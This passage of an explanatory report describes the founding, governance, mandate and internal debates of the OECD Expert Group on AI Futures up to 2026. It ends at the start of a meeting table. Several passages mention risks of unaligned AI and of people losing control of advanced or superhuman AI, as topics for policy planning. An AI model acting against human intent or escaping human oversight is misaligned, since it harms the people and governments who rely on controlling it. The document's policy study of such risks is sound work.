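# The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures: founding, mandate and place in the OECD's work on AI

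## Why the OECD set up the group, 2022 to July 2023

The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures is an advisory group of specialists in artificial intelligence (AI). It helps governments prepare for how AI may develop in the medium and long term, including the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. The OECD.AI Policy Observatory and the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit (SFU) convene the group. It first met on 13 July 2023, when it had 54 members from at least 21 countries, drawn from government, business, universities and civil society.

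### The OECD and the two units that convene the group

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of 38 countries, most of them rich democracies. It compares its members' policies and sets non-binding standards. Its permanent staff, the Secretariat, does the research and drafting. In May 2019 the OECD adopted its AI Principles, which its concept note for the expert group calls the world's first intergovernmental standards on AI. *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI* (Wyckoff, 2022) divides the principles into two lists of five. The first covers the qualities of trustworthy AI: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. The second covers national policy and international co-operation, including research funding and preparing workers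 for changes in their jobs.

The Observatory, the Secretariat's team and website for AI policy, helps governments put the principles into practice. The SFU belongs to the Office of the Secretary-General and works across all the OECD's subjects. Cass-Beggs, Markle and colleagues, writing as members of the unit during the COVID-19 pandemic, defined strategic foresight as "a structured approach to exploring possible future changes" and what they imply for decisions today. Practitioners look for early signs of change, build several scenarios and design strategies that could work in a wide range of them, without trying to predict which one will come true.

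The same authors sketched three versions of the world in 2035 and in passing named "unaligned artificial intelligence", meaning AI whose behaviour departs from what people intend, as an emerging existential risk, alongside engineered pandemics. An existential risk threatens humanity's survival or its long-term prospects. They doubted that the international institutions built after the Second World War could guard against unaligned AI or engineered pandemics. The unit had therefore at least noted the subject well before it had an expert group to discuss it with.

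### The closed workshop of October 2022

The OECD's *AI Futures* page lists the meetings connected with this work. The earliest was a roundtable with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on "AI by 2032", held on 11 January 2022. The second, a closed workshop on 20 October 2022, shows much more clearly what the staff were worried about.

The SFU and the OECD's AI Unit, which runs the Observatory, convened the workshop under an SFU project then called "Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks". Nine OECD staff and eleven people from outside the organisation attended. Four of the eleven worked at AI companies, two at DeepMind and one each at Anthropic and OpenAI. Four came from research or policy centres, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The others were an engineering professor from Carnegie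 Mellon, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Hamish Hobbs of Longview Philanthropy. Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said at a meeting but not who said it.

According to the OECD summary, participants agreed that future AI could produce critical risks, "including potential existential risks", and that these deserved governments' attention. They said that narrow systems, not only AGI, could cause critical harm, and that many of the risks grow continuously as systems become more capable and more widely used, which is a reason to act before they escalate. Their examples included AI in cyber weapons, mass manipulation, unreliable systems in chemical or nuclear plants, and the loss of high-wage jobs such as programming. They also said to watch for the point when large models trained on vast amounts of text or images, combined with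 reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), begin to act directly in the world, for example through the internet.

They suggested that the OECD could develop good practices and standards for AI safety and serve as an "independent, neutral, apolitical authority" that gathers information, assesses current and future levels of risk and recommends ways to reduce them. They also wanted governments to measure AI progress and urged the OECD and others to seek money for monitoring risk. The summary proposes that the OECD bring the main AI actors together, but it does not propose a standing expert group.

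The participants agreed that extreme risks deserve attention, but this may not reflect wider expert opinion, because the staff had invited a small, selected group of people who already studied such risks. A note at the end of the summary calls the workshop an initial scoping discussion among experts "focused on the long-term risks from AI systems", with broader input to follow. One of the participants' closing points was that there was very little understanding of how significant the risks are.

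The project has since been renamed "Anticipating and managing emerging global transformations". The OECD now describes it as an initiative on transformative change, in particular from AI and biotechnology, and names the expert group as part of it. The description gives no date or reason for the new name, and the shorter version, the OECD's *Anticipating and managing emerging global transformations*, gives no reason either. The older term "existential risk" is still among the keywords of the OECD's *Framework on management of emerging critical risks*, which the SFU helped to develop.

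### A conference, a forum and three co-chairs

Duncan Cass-Beggs, who had led the SFU since 2016, left in 2022, soon after opening the workshop with the head of the AI Unit, Karine Perset, according to the OECD's *Duncan Cass-Beggs*. The work on AI continued under his successor, Rafał Kierzenkowski, who took up the post in January 2023, according to the McGuinness Institute, a New Zealand think tank.

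From 27 to 30 March 2023 the OECD held a public conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills (AI-WIPS), part of a programme of the same name that the German Labour Ministry supports. OECD staff had described AI foresight as one strand of that programme at the October workshop. The mood had changed since then, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November. In the conference agenda for the first day, the OECD described the new AI tools as a wake-up call and mentioned risks, "even existential ones". OpenAI demonstrated its new model, GPT-4. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who directs the Centre for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, warned in his keynote against deploying machines on a global scale when people do not understand how they work and cannot predict what they can do.

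Two days later the Observatory ran a panel on where AI might go in the medium and long term. *AI Foresight*, the OECD's summary of the session, reports that the speakers shared these worries about the next ten years: opaque systems, public misconceptions about what AI can do, misalignment, a development race among companies and governments, growing inequality, and failures that spread between connected systems. Michael Schönstein, head of strategic foresight at the German Labour Ministry, argued that AI may bring higher returns when skilled workers use it, and so widen existing inequality.

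Hobbs was also on the panel, now listed as an adviser both at Longview and to the SFU. He said the OECD Expert Group on AI Futures would play a prominent part in guidelines and advice to governments. If the summary reports him accurately, the group existed at least as a plan by the end of March. Longview Philanthropy's page *Hamish Hobbs* describes him as "embedded" in the SFU, where he led a project on how the OECD could better help states manage "long-term, extreme risks". The OECD's page *Hamish Hobbs* also describes him as a Longview adviser who supports the unit. GovAI's later page *Hamish Hobbs* places him in the SFU, leading the project under its new name.

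The OECD says the group's three co-chairs were announced "shortly after" the conference. They were Russell, Schönstein and Francesca Rossi, who leads work on AI ethics at IBM. The announcement probably came between 30 March and 31 May, the day the OECD held a roundtable with all three as co-chairs. Russell spoke at an open forum on generative AI and foresight on 19 April, but the OECD's descriptions of the event, including its *AI Futures* video page, do not mention an announcement there.

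The three come from a university, a government and a company. Russell and Schönstein had both just spoken at the AI-WIPS conference, and Schönstein worked for the ministry that supports the programme. The OECD does not explain in its accounts of the founding how it chose them.

### The G7 request and the May roundtable

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), the forum of large advanced economies, met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May 2023. On the second day they issued the *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023). In its paragraph on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), they encouraged bodies "such as the OECD to consider analysis on the impact of policy developments". They asked the Global Partnership on AI, then a separate intergovernmental initiative, to run practical projects. They also told their ministers to set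 up a "Hiroshima AI process" to discuss generative AI, in co-operation with both organisations.

Eleven days later, on 31 May, the Observatory and the SFU held an online roundtable on generative AI. The OECD presented it as a response to a G7 "mandate", although the G7 had only encouraged it to consider analysis. The OECD's summary of the discussion, *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* (2023), exists in two versions. In the earlier one, the OECD wrote that the G7 had "charged" it with the work, but it changed this to "encouraged" and "asked" in the edited version, which is closer to the communiqué.

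The OECD used the expert group before the group had met. The three co-chairs and 14 other experts took part, and the OECD drew on candidates for membership. The agenda had three questions, all about technology already in use: how governments might control the release of powerful generative models, how regulators could experiment in ways that help both countries and companies, and how to compare AI's abilities with people's.

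On the first question, speakers suggested that regulators, researchers, advocacy groups and auditors get access to a model before its release. Another proposal was to follow healthcare, where standards specify the evidence that makers of digital tools can use to show a benefit. Applied to AI, this would move the burden of proof from outside critics to developers. Several contributions favoured rules for particular applications over rules for the technology as a whole. The written submissions included the view that regulators should not let AI "panic" crowd out flexible rules, but also the view that voluntary compliance was too weak and that governments could require developers to test for dangerous capabilities.

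The discussion of measurement soon turned to jobs. Participants proposed using vacancies and wage data from sites such as LinkedIn to see which tasks employers still wanted people to do and whether pay was under pressure. They disagreed about labelling AI output. Some wanted machines to identify themselves, but a sceptic replied that no label could reliably show who had done a task in work such as customer support, where people and software share tasks to varying degrees.

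The OECD also prepared a stocktaking report on generative AI for the Hiroshima process, which G7 ministers endorsed that September.

### The announcement and the first meeting

The co-chairs introduced the group to the public in an article on the OECD site on 12 July 2023, the day before it met. They wrote that expert opinion on AI ranged from "a golden age of humanity to an extinction-level risk", and that they had worked with the two OECD teams for several months to recruit members. They had looked for people from different regions and fields, of different genders, and with different views on current disputes about AI. They promised public consultations on draft reports and immediately opened an online discussion.

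At the first meeting, on 13 July, members introduced themselves and gave their views on a plan of work that the Secretariat had proposed after feedback from government delegates. The participant list in the OECD summary helps show where the group came from. It has 54 names, which matches the group's stated size, though four are OECD staff. Some members could not join that day, so the list may be closer to a membership list than an attendance record.

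Seven of the eleven outside experts from the October 2022 workshop are on it: Anthony Aguirre, Hobbs, Jade Leung, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Helen Toner, Conrad Tucker and Jess Whittlestone. Cass-Beggs is also on it, as an independent expert. Four of the five speakers on the March foresight panel are on it as well.

A second set of members came from the May roundtable. Eight of its 14 experts appear on the July list, and none of them had attended the 2022 workshop. They include people from the digital-rights organisation Access Now, the AI Now Institute and the German engineering association VDE. By July, the workshop's specialists in long-term risk were a minority in a much more mixed group.

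### The stated reasons and the order of events

The OECD gave three main reasons for creating the group. In the concept note, it said that policy discussions often dealt with existing problems while the long-term effects of AI remained largely unknown. The co-chairs added that the technology was advancing at a "breakneck" pace. *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, a later OECD paper, also says that AI was changing fast and policymakers needed help to anticipate it. The third reason, given in the summary of the first meeting, was that few international efforts looked at the technology's future.

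These reasons fit the chronology but leave out its beginning. The October 2022 workshop came about six weeks before ChatGPT, so the boom in generative AI cannot have started the OECD's interest in extreme risks. The boom more plausibly explains why a small closed discussion grew into a large public group within nine months. If Hobbs was already speaking of the group in March, the G7 did not prompt its creation either. The Hiroshima request gave its prospective members an early task.

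Neither the concept note nor the co-chairs' article mentions the 2022 workshop or the existential-risks project, and the OECD's published summaries do not record who decided to create the group, or when. The evidence that the group began with the workshop is therefore limited to the dates, the shared conveners and the seven names that appear on both lists. The AI-WIPS foresight work was under way at the same time, and a report for that programme was among the group's first planned outputs, so the group may also have grown out of that work.

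## Where the group sits in the OECD and what authority it has

The Expert Group on AI Futures gives advice but cannot make decisions for the OECD. It belongs to a network of outside experts who advise a working party of government officials, which answers to one of the OECD's policy committees. Unlike the OECD's other expert groups on AI, it has a link to the Secretary-General's office, through the Strategic Foresight Unit (SFU).

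### From the Council to the expert groups

The Council, made up of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, takes the OECD's official decisions. The committees below it each cover a particular policy field and have one or more working parties. In 2023 the committee responsible for AI was the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), where delegates from member and partner countries discussed digitalisation and innovation.

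CDEP left AI to its Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), which it created in early 2022 by turning an informal expert group on national AI policies into an official body. The members are mainly national officials in charge of AI policy, according to the OECD page on the working party, and their priority is to help governments apply the AI Principles. An earlier expert group, which worked on the proposal behind the AI Principles in 2018 and 2019, used the same initials. The OECD list of that group's members includes five people who later joined the Expert Group on AI Futures: Osamu Sudoh, Marko Grobelnik, Nozha Boujemaa, Pam Dixon and Michael Schönstein, who represented Germany.

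AIGO gave direction to the Observatory, which in 2023 was part of the Digital Economy Policy Division in the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation. Both received informal advice from the OECD.AI Network of Experts (ONE AI). In July 2019, CDEP agreed to create this network, which first met in early 2020. CDEP has renewed the network's mandate every year since, according to the OECD's (2024) terms of reference for participants.

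Most of the network's work takes place in expert groups on particular subjects. The OECD named four groups in its 2023 concept note. By early 2024, according to the OECD's notice of a briefing for members of parliament, the network had more than 350 experts in six groups on AI futures, risk and accountability, incidents, an AI index, data and privacy, and computing and climate.

### The link to the Secretary-General's office

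In the concept note, the OECD describes the partnership with the SFU as specific to the futures group. The Observatory's staff contribute their link to AIGO and their experience assessing AI risks and tracking AI incidents. The SFU contributes foresight methods and its own project on extreme risks. At the group's second meeting, in September 2023, Jamie Berryhill of the Observatory presented the results of a member survey, and Hamish Hobbs then explained for the SFU how staff would turn the results into scenarios.

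The terms of reference allow AIGO's staff to manage an expert group jointly with another OECD body, and members of both bodies may then nominate experts. It is unclear how this applies to the AI Futures group, because the SFU is a team of staff and not a committee of national delegates.

The Observatory team and the co-chairs propose the topics for each meeting. They may consider the OECD's programme of work, current political and social trends, and what members want to discuss. The concept note gives the SFU no formal part in proposing topics, although SFU staff have regularly presented work at the meetings.

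### What the group can and cannot do

Under the terms of reference, the expert groups "are not official bodies of the OECD". They cannot take official decisions or issue guidance on the organisation's behalf, and their members do not represent it. The Council adopts standards such as the AI Principles, and even those are not binding. The futures group therefore does not negotiate standards, and no government has to follow its advice.

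An informal group can still influence a standard. The experts of 2018 and 2019 had no power to adopt anything either, but their proposal became the basis of the AI Principles. The futures group has a less direct route to influencing standards, since its task under the concept note is to produce reports and policy recommendations, not to prepare a standard.

The OECD's remit also limits what the group can recommend. When a member asked in June 2024 for more attention to national security, the Secretariat replied that defence is outside that remit.

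Members serve renewable one-year terms, and the OECD does not pay them. The terms of reference set a minimum commitment of about two and a half hours a month, with three to five hours expected of co-chairs. The Secretariat nominates the co-chairs and selects them in consultation with member countries. It prepares the agendas with the co-chairs, writes the meeting summaries and drafts the reports. Because members give so little time, Secretariat staff probably have a large influence on what is published under the group's name.

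The co-chairs aim for full consensus, meaning that nobody speaks against a report or recommendation. They can accept "rough consensus" if at least half the participants plus one agree. If the group reaches neither, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report, but it must describe the disagreement neutrally.

### Who the members are

About a third of the 54 founding members were women, a share the OECD said it would try to raise. By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members. Several said this was too many for everyone to contribute properly at a meeting, and suggested smaller groups on particular topics.

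In 2023, the government members included Ziv Katzir of Israel's Innovation Authority and Takayuki Honda of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Juha Heikkilä came from the European Commission. Company members included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Laurens van der Maaten of Meta. Members from research institutions included the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, the bioethicist Effy Vayena of ETH Zürich and Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Mila AI institute in Quebec. Civil society members included Daniel Leufer of Access Now and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum.

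Under the 2024 terms of reference, each OECD country may nominate up to two experts as members of each group. Four recognised bodies, representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community, may also nominate people. The co-chairs decide whether to invite a nominee. They and the Secretariat can also invite experts directly to fill a gap in knowledge or improve the group's balance.

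At the first meeting, some members worried that the OECD would become a "standard maker" and developing countries "standard takers", even though those countries might prefer other ways of governing AI. Another expert said in September that the Global South had very different needs. Their concern had some basis, since none of the institutions on the July 2023 membership list is based in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

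The OECD responded by recruiting more widely and consulting people outside the group. In July 2023, it promised to give a voice to other stakeholders, including people whom AI may affect. The OECD says on the group's web page that anyone may take part in its public consultations. It also held the September 2023 meeting twice, on different days, to suit more time zones.

In 2024 the OECD consulted experts and the public on thresholds for advanced AI, meaning levels of risk or capability at which extra rules might apply. According to the OECD summary of the group's November 2024 meeting, 166 people from the expert network answered a survey and 45 took part in the public consultation. The summary does not list their countries, so these figures do not show whether the exercise reached many people outside rich countries.

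### The merger with GPAI in 2024

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 as a separate initiative of governments, with its secretariat at the OECD. The hosting agreement was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed. An extension to the end of June 2024 gave the members time to decide whether to move the secretariat elsewhere or form a joint partnership with the OECD. They chose the partnership in March 2024, as GPAI (2024) explains in the concept note for the merger. The OECD (2024) announced the partnership, which began with 44 member countries, at a summit in New Delhi that July.

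Six of the 44 members do not belong to the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. All members take part on an equal footing. Ministers give general direction through the partnership's Council, which is separate from the OECD Council. Government delegates meet at least twice a year in a Plenary, which approves the work programme and the papers. A Steering Group prepares proposals between those meetings but makes no decisions.

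GPAI planned to merge its own experts with ONE AI into a single expert community, and any member country could nominate people to it. This addressed the worry about rich countries more directly than public consultation did, but it did not guarantee a more balanced futures group.

The plan also made the co-chairs of expert groups non-voting observers in the Plenary and gave them a place on the Steering Group. The co-chairs of the futures group could therefore speak directly to the governments that approve the papers. *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a later OECD summary of the structure, lists governments, business, civil society and GPAI's expert centres among the Steering Group's members but does not mention co-chairs. The summary may be simplified, or the membership may have changed.

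The main bodies around the group changed as follows.

| Role | In 2023 | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| OECD committee responsible for AI | Committee on Digital Economy Policy | Digital Policy Committee (the same committee, renamed in 2024) |
| Government delegates who review papers | AIGO | GPAI Plenary |
| Staff who convene the group with the SFU | OECD.AI Policy Observatory | Division on AI and Emerging Digital Technologies |
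| Wider body of experts | ONE AI | GPAI expert community |

It is unclear whether AIGO still formally exists as a working party, but the Plenary has probably taken over its part in reviewing the futures group's papers. For the rest of 2024, the merger plan made AIGO's chair, the Slovak Republic, co-chair of the Plenary with India and put the countries that led AIGO on the Steering Group. GPAI did not say in the plan that AIGO would close. The futures group met straight after an AIGO meeting in June 2024, but in November it met straight after the GPAI Plenary.

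The merger also brought the group into contact with GPAI's expert support centre in Tokyo, one of three national centres that propose and run practical AI projects. The others are in Montreal and Paris, and each host country funds its own. At the November 2024 meeting, Yuko Harayama, who heads the Tokyo centre, presented three project ideas for 2025, on AI agents, "red lines" for AI in high-risk industries, and safety by design. GPAI members reviewed the same ideas separately. Harayama also gave closing remarks in a discussion of AI agents the following March, according to the OECD (2025). The centre therefore helped suggest the group's work, but the two OECD teams still convened the group and the three co-chairs still led it.

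### How a paper reaches publication

The group's first major paper, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, began under the old arrangements. In June 2024 Francesca Rossi asked members to comment on the draft. According to the OECD's record, the Secretariat was to incorporate their comments and send the draft to AIGO for review before publication. The paper was published on 14 November 2024, the day of the group's sixth meeting.

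Since the merger, governments have more chances to intervene. Under the GPAI plan, the Secretariat writes an outline with the relevant experts and takes it to the Steering Group and then the Plenary for comments. The Secretariat then drafts the full paper in consultation with the experts and submits it to the Plenary, which can approve it and declassify it for publication. The Plenary decides by consensus, so a single government could in principle hold up a paper that all the experts supported.

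*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, published in February 2026, has a GPAI document number. In it, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) thank nine national delegations for their contributions and the members of the futures group for their comments. The delegations include those of Brazil and India, which are not OECD members, and Saudi Arabia, which joined GPAI only in February 2026.

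The two papers differ in status. The OECD labels the 2024 paper a "policy paper", and the EconPapers catalogue lists the OECD as its author. The staff describe it as "informed by insights from the Expert Group", so the group advised on it but did not write it. The 2026 paper by Hobbs and colleagues is a working paper with six named authors, all OECD staff. According to its disclaimer, it does not represent the official position of the OECD or of any OECD or GPAI member country. The views are the authors' own, and working papers may present preliminary results. It would therefore be wrong to cite its scenarios as the position of the OECD or the agreed position of the expert group.

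This difference fits a proposal that Rossi presented in June 2024. Under it, the OECD would keep formal publications for subjects where the full support of its member countries added the most value, and use blog posts or working papers to share exploratory ideas quickly.

### The group in late 2026

GPAI now has 46 member countries and the European Union, with more than 500 experts in working groups that follow its programme of work. The OECD still lists AI Futures as a subject on the OECD.AI website, next to subjects that came from GPAI's former working groups, such as responsible AI and data governance. The three national centres have their own projects for 2026, on topics such as data sharing and multilingual AI. None of the projects highlighted in the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* is about the long-term future of AI.

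The futures group still appears on the OECD's website, but there is little public evidence that it meets regularly. The latest meeting on the OECD's list is the seventh, on 17 March 2025, more than a year and a half ago. The list leaves out the fourth meeting, though, so the group may have met again without a published summary. At the seventh meeting, the co-chairs planned to move detailed work into sub-groups, which may meet separately. Members also commented on the 2026 paper, which uses information up to October 2025, so some of them were probably still advising the staff that year.

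The OECD Expert Group on Strategic Foresight is a separate body that informally advises the SFU on foresight methods and emerging topics across the OECD's work. Secretary-General Mathias Cormann announced it on 6 February 2025, according to the McGuinness Institute, whose founder, Wendy McGuinness, is a member of the group. It has ten members and two co-chairs, Rafał Kierzenkowski, the head of the SFU, and Aaron Maniam of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Both co-chairs were on the futures group's participant list in July 2023.

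## What the group was asked to do, and how members disagreed about it

The OECD published two descriptions of the group's task in July 2023, one in the concept note and one in the co-chairs' announcement. The descriptions differ on AGI and AI safety.

### The mandate

| Subject | Concept note | Co-chairs' announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Key milestones in its possible development | The same |
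| Benefits and risks | Those of the medium to long term | The same |
| Policy | Ways to steer AI towards its benefits and limit its risks | The same |
| Present systems, such as generative AI | Where they may be heading | Where they may be heading, and their wider effects on society |
| AI safety | Best practices | Absent |
| AGI | A separate paragraph after the five points | The fifth point, on identifying and reducing its risks |

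The OECD's concept note defined AGI as the stage at which AI could exceed human intelligence across a broad range of activities. The group was to consider the possibility that AGI would arrive in the long term. The co-chairs gave AGI more prominence in their announcement on the OECD site but mentioned only its risks, "taking into account differing views on likelihood and timing". They also listed an inability to control superhuman intelligence among the risks that OECD staff were already studying, along with disinformation and digital divides.

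The OECD has not explained why the two lists differ. Both lists are so broad that the group could study almost anything about the future of AI, so what it did first depended more on the plan of work than on the mandate.

### The six-step plan

The plan that the Secretariat drew up after feedback from AIGO had six steps, according to the OECD summary of the first meeting:

1. **Stocktaking:** collect possible future risks, benefits and policy approaches.
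2. **Prioritising:** choose which of these the group would work on in the coming year.
3. **Scenarios:** summarise research on the chosen issues and describe desirable and undesirable futures.
4. **Governance gaps:** look at how well current efforts deal with the main risks, and propose solutions where they fall short.
5. **Recommendations:** set out priorities and recommendations for governments to review.
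6. **Next priorities:** discuss how to act on the recommendations and choose the group's next subjects.

Members broadly supported the plan and liked its use of scenarios and its attention to good futures as well as bad ones. Some wanted more than scenarios, such as a close look at one future, for example one where scientific productivity recovers or one where artificial agents erode human autonomy. A written comment recommended that the group show its worth early by making progress on one specific, achievable goal.

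The plan did not commit the group in advance to any subject, including AGI, so members could support it while disagreeing about what mattered most.

### The dispute over AGI

In the concept note, the OECD acknowledged that views differed on when AGI might arrive, if at all. But it claimed, without citing a survey or other source, a "broad consensus among experts" on the need to plan for the possibility and reduce its risks well in advance. The claim would describe the October 2022 workshop fairly well, since its participants agreed on extreme risks.

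At the expert group's first meeting, members disagreed about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was possible and what it might do, including whether it posed existential risks. They also disagreed about how much research and debate should go to these long-term questions compared with the more immediate effects of narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks).

The claim and the disagreement are partly compatible, because someone who thinks AGI is unlikely may still want governments to plan for it. But members disagreed about how much time and money that planning deserved. They probably agreed on little more than that governments should not ignore the possibility of AGI.

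The fullest record of the disagreement is the OECD's summary of a June 2024 session, when the group was choosing subjects for its second year. AGI came up throughout. Several members wanted to study its consequences in more depth, noting that some AI experts and industry leaders expected it by 2027 or sooner, and asked how governments and societies could prepare. Several called for a dedicated workstream to explore different AGI scenarios, including how to keep its actions in line with human preferences and how to address the risk that people would struggle to stay in control.

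Several other members thought that AGI already received too much attention, both from people who predicted doom and from people who predicted utopia. One accepted that AGI was worth discussing but did not want it to dominate. This member argued that people may have overestimated generative AI at first, and that narrow systems could cause tremendous problems without becoming AGI. They also said that big technology companies often drove the discussion of AGI to help secure funding. Another participant wanted to give priority to the risks with the most empirical support and the largest likely impact.

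The argument about funding is a reason to be wary of companies' forecasts, but it does not settle whether the risks are real. Most of the outside experts at the 2022 workshop did not work for AI companies, and they took extreme risks seriously too. The argument about narrow systems is stronger, and the workshop participants had made it themselves. Ranking risks by evidence favours risks that have already begun to appear. Nobody has built AGI, so it cannot have caused any incidents and would score low on empirical support even if it were dangerous.

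Members also disagreed about the concept of AGI. Some questioned whether it was coherent, and others pointed out that it had no agreed definition. The OECD's own definition had changed. The concept note required AGI to exceed human intelligence, but by June 2024 AGI only had to match human intelligence. *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter of the OECD's Digital Economy Outlook, calls AGI "a controversial concept" and reports many experts' view that speculation about it draws attention away from the benefits and risks of existing and near-term systems.

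According to the same chapter, some experts prefer the term "artificial capable intelligence" for systems that could transform society with little human supervision but may fall short of AGI. In September 2023, a member had already asked the group to study this stage, arguing that people underrated current developments.

In June 2024, some members suggested ways to avoid the dispute. One proposed scenarios of "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically while familiar problems remain, such as language models inventing facts. Others wanted to study how people and machines could work together, either in addition to AGI or instead of it. Another argument was that the group should cover AGI simply because the press and AI companies were discussing it so much, and governments needed to understand the different sides.

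The dispute continued in November 2024, although the OECD summary of that month's meeting does not mention it. *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, published by group member Daniel Faggella's research company, Emerj, describes a "notable divide" over the likelihood and urgency of AGI risks. Some participants worried about losing control of advanced systems, but most hesitated to make this a near-term priority. This is one attendee's account, and GPAI delegates could also attend, so most of the group's own members may not have shared that hesitation.

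### Open-source models, recommendations and safety

At the first meeting, members also disagreed about open-source AI, meaning models that developers release for others to use and adapt. Some saw it as a way to stop companies from restricting access to the most important models. Others feared misuse and accidents if powerful models had too few controls. According to the OECD summary, members seemed to agree in September 2023 that a complete ban on advanced AI would do harm and that more controlled release might help.

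By November 2024 the discussion had moved on to how to assess the risks and benefits of openness. Participants noted that these depended on context and had to be assessed case by case, and they wanted research into systematic ways of doing so. However, this approach gives governments no general rule, and an assessment is of little use if the developer has already released the model.

Members also disagreed about what the group should produce. Some wanted it to recommend policies that anticipated future needs, while others wanted it to settle the values behind those policies first. The supporters of recommendations largely prevailed. The OECD's November 2024 paper lists ten policy priorities, including clearer rules on liability, "red lines" for AI and investment in AI safety. The OECD had already stated its values in its AI Principles, which probably made it easier to go straight to policy.

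Members did not fully agree about regulation. In its first summary, the OECD recorded two views under "points of convergence": a call to speed up international agreements on AI harms, and the view of some experts that governments tend to regulate too early, on the basis of hypothetical harms.

In September one expert argued that laws not specific to AI, such as data protection law, might be the most effective way to deal with some harms. Another wanted governments to build their capacity to regulate AI specifically, which this expert thought required technical staff, money, legal power to impose penalties, political support, and enough international co-operation to stop activity from moving elsewhere.

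Experts at the same meeting disagreed about safety and governance, mainly about which should come first. One expert wanted debates about AI's broad effects on society to take priority over the narrower subject of AI safety. Another agreed that governance was the final goal but saw safety work as a necessary step, because it would make governments better able to regulate.

Members also argued about whether nuclear treaties were a good model for AI. One expert thought the comparison soon failed because AI's harms are invisible, but others replied that radiation is also invisible.

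### Reporting disagreement instead of forcing consensus

The group responded to these disputes by reporting them. At the first meeting, members agreed that the group should respect diverging views in its discussions and publications, and not water down new ideas to reach a moderate common position. But one speaker argued that narrowing the disagreement over the likelihood of existential risks would make effective policy possible.

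In September members discussed how to handle disagreement. They suggested repeating the group's survey later to see whether anyone had changed their mind, and discussing the items on which answers varied most to find out why. They also proposed the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a contested subject until they agree on a fair description of their disagreement. The Secretariat said it would consider a repeat survey and look further into the disagreements. It also promised to send members drafts of future publications so that they could check whether the descriptions were fair.

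The co-chairs and the Secretariat went further in June 2024 and proposed studying disagreements, such as the debate about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. By November, sixteen months after its first meeting, the group had agreed on the principle, but participants were still asking for a clear process for handling internal disagreements. One expert suggested publishing the distribution of members' opinions instead of relying on consensus. The co-chairs' duty to aim for full consensus also fits poorly with what the members wanted.

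In their 2026 paper, Hobbs and colleagues treated AGI as one variant of the fastest of four scenarios. They called all four plausible without giving probabilities or reporting how many experts held each view. Members on both sides could accept this, but it does not help a government decide how much to spend on preparing for AGI. Governments would learn more from a distribution of the experts' opinions than from a neutral description of two sides.

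### How the remit narrowed in 2024

In June 2024 Francesca Rossi presented a strategy for the group's second year, which she summed up as "narrow, deep, and unique". The group had spent its first year mapping the whole field. It would now study a few subjects in depth, choosing those where it and the OECD could add something others could not.

Members agreed that the group should work on future issues and leave present ones to other OECD groups and teams. They also wanted to avoid duplicating work done elsewhere, which had been a concern since the first meeting. They expected this to become harder as more countries set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced AI.

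Choosing the topics was harder. The OECD needed 15 headings to cover members' suggestions, which ranged from AGI and quantum computing to climate change, jobs and the concentration of power. One member warned that the OECD's Education Directorate was already working on some of the proposed topics.

The Tokyo centre's three project proposals that November were more specific:

- **Agentic AI:** study the benefits and risks of systems that act with some independence, and develop a way to classify them.
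- **Red lines:** review existing limits on AI in high-risk industries, and identify limits that were both technically achievable and politically feasible.
- **Safe AI by design:** compare ways of building safety into systems, and create a collection of tools and good practices.

Participants agreed that agentic AI was relevant but wanted a clear definition. One expert thought red lines were timely because provisions of the European Union's AI Act were due to take effect in February 2025, but warned that bans could also block useful applications.

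Participants then broadly agreed that the group's comparative advantage included foresight methods such as scenarios. They settled on two areas of work: how AI's capabilities might develop, and how those capabilities might affect particular sectors and groups, such as healthcare, education and children.

This choice also suited a group that disagreed about AGI. At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio and Benjamin Prud'homme presented the draft *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which found that experts disagree about some risks mainly because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. If that is right, scenarios with different speeds of progress address a main cause of the dispute without members having to agree on a forecast.

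In March 2025 the group began with two subjects, AI capabilities and agentic AI, according to the OECD summary. Red lines and safety by design were not on the agenda. Of the three projects, the collection of good practices proposed under safety by design was the closest to the "best practices in AI safety" in the concept note. The OECD does not explain why the group did not take it up, but the wish not to duplicate the safety institutes' work may have been one reason.

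Members disagreed about scope even under the narrower remit. The co-chairs proposed scenarios at four levels, from a plateau in AI's capabilities to transformative advances. Several experts found this too limited, because the future also depends on how reliable AI is, who controls the leading models, how widely people use them and how governments respond. Some said it would be hard to draw policy conclusions without that context. Others replied that scenarios need firm limits to be rigorous and comparable.

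As a compromise, participants proposed that the group work on technical scenarios first and the social and political context later. This would postpone much of the work on AI's wider effects on society, which the co-chairs had made part of the group's task in their 2023 announcement.

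## How the group has worked and what it has produced, 2023 to 2026

The group spent its first year mapping possible benefits, risks and policies, then turned to scenarios of how far AI might advance. Each phase contributed to one main OECD paper, the first in November 2024 and the second in February 2026. The Secretariat did the research and writing, while members scored lists, debated and commented on drafts.

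### Meetings and their summaries

| Meeting | Date | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 July 2023 | Introductions and the plan of work |
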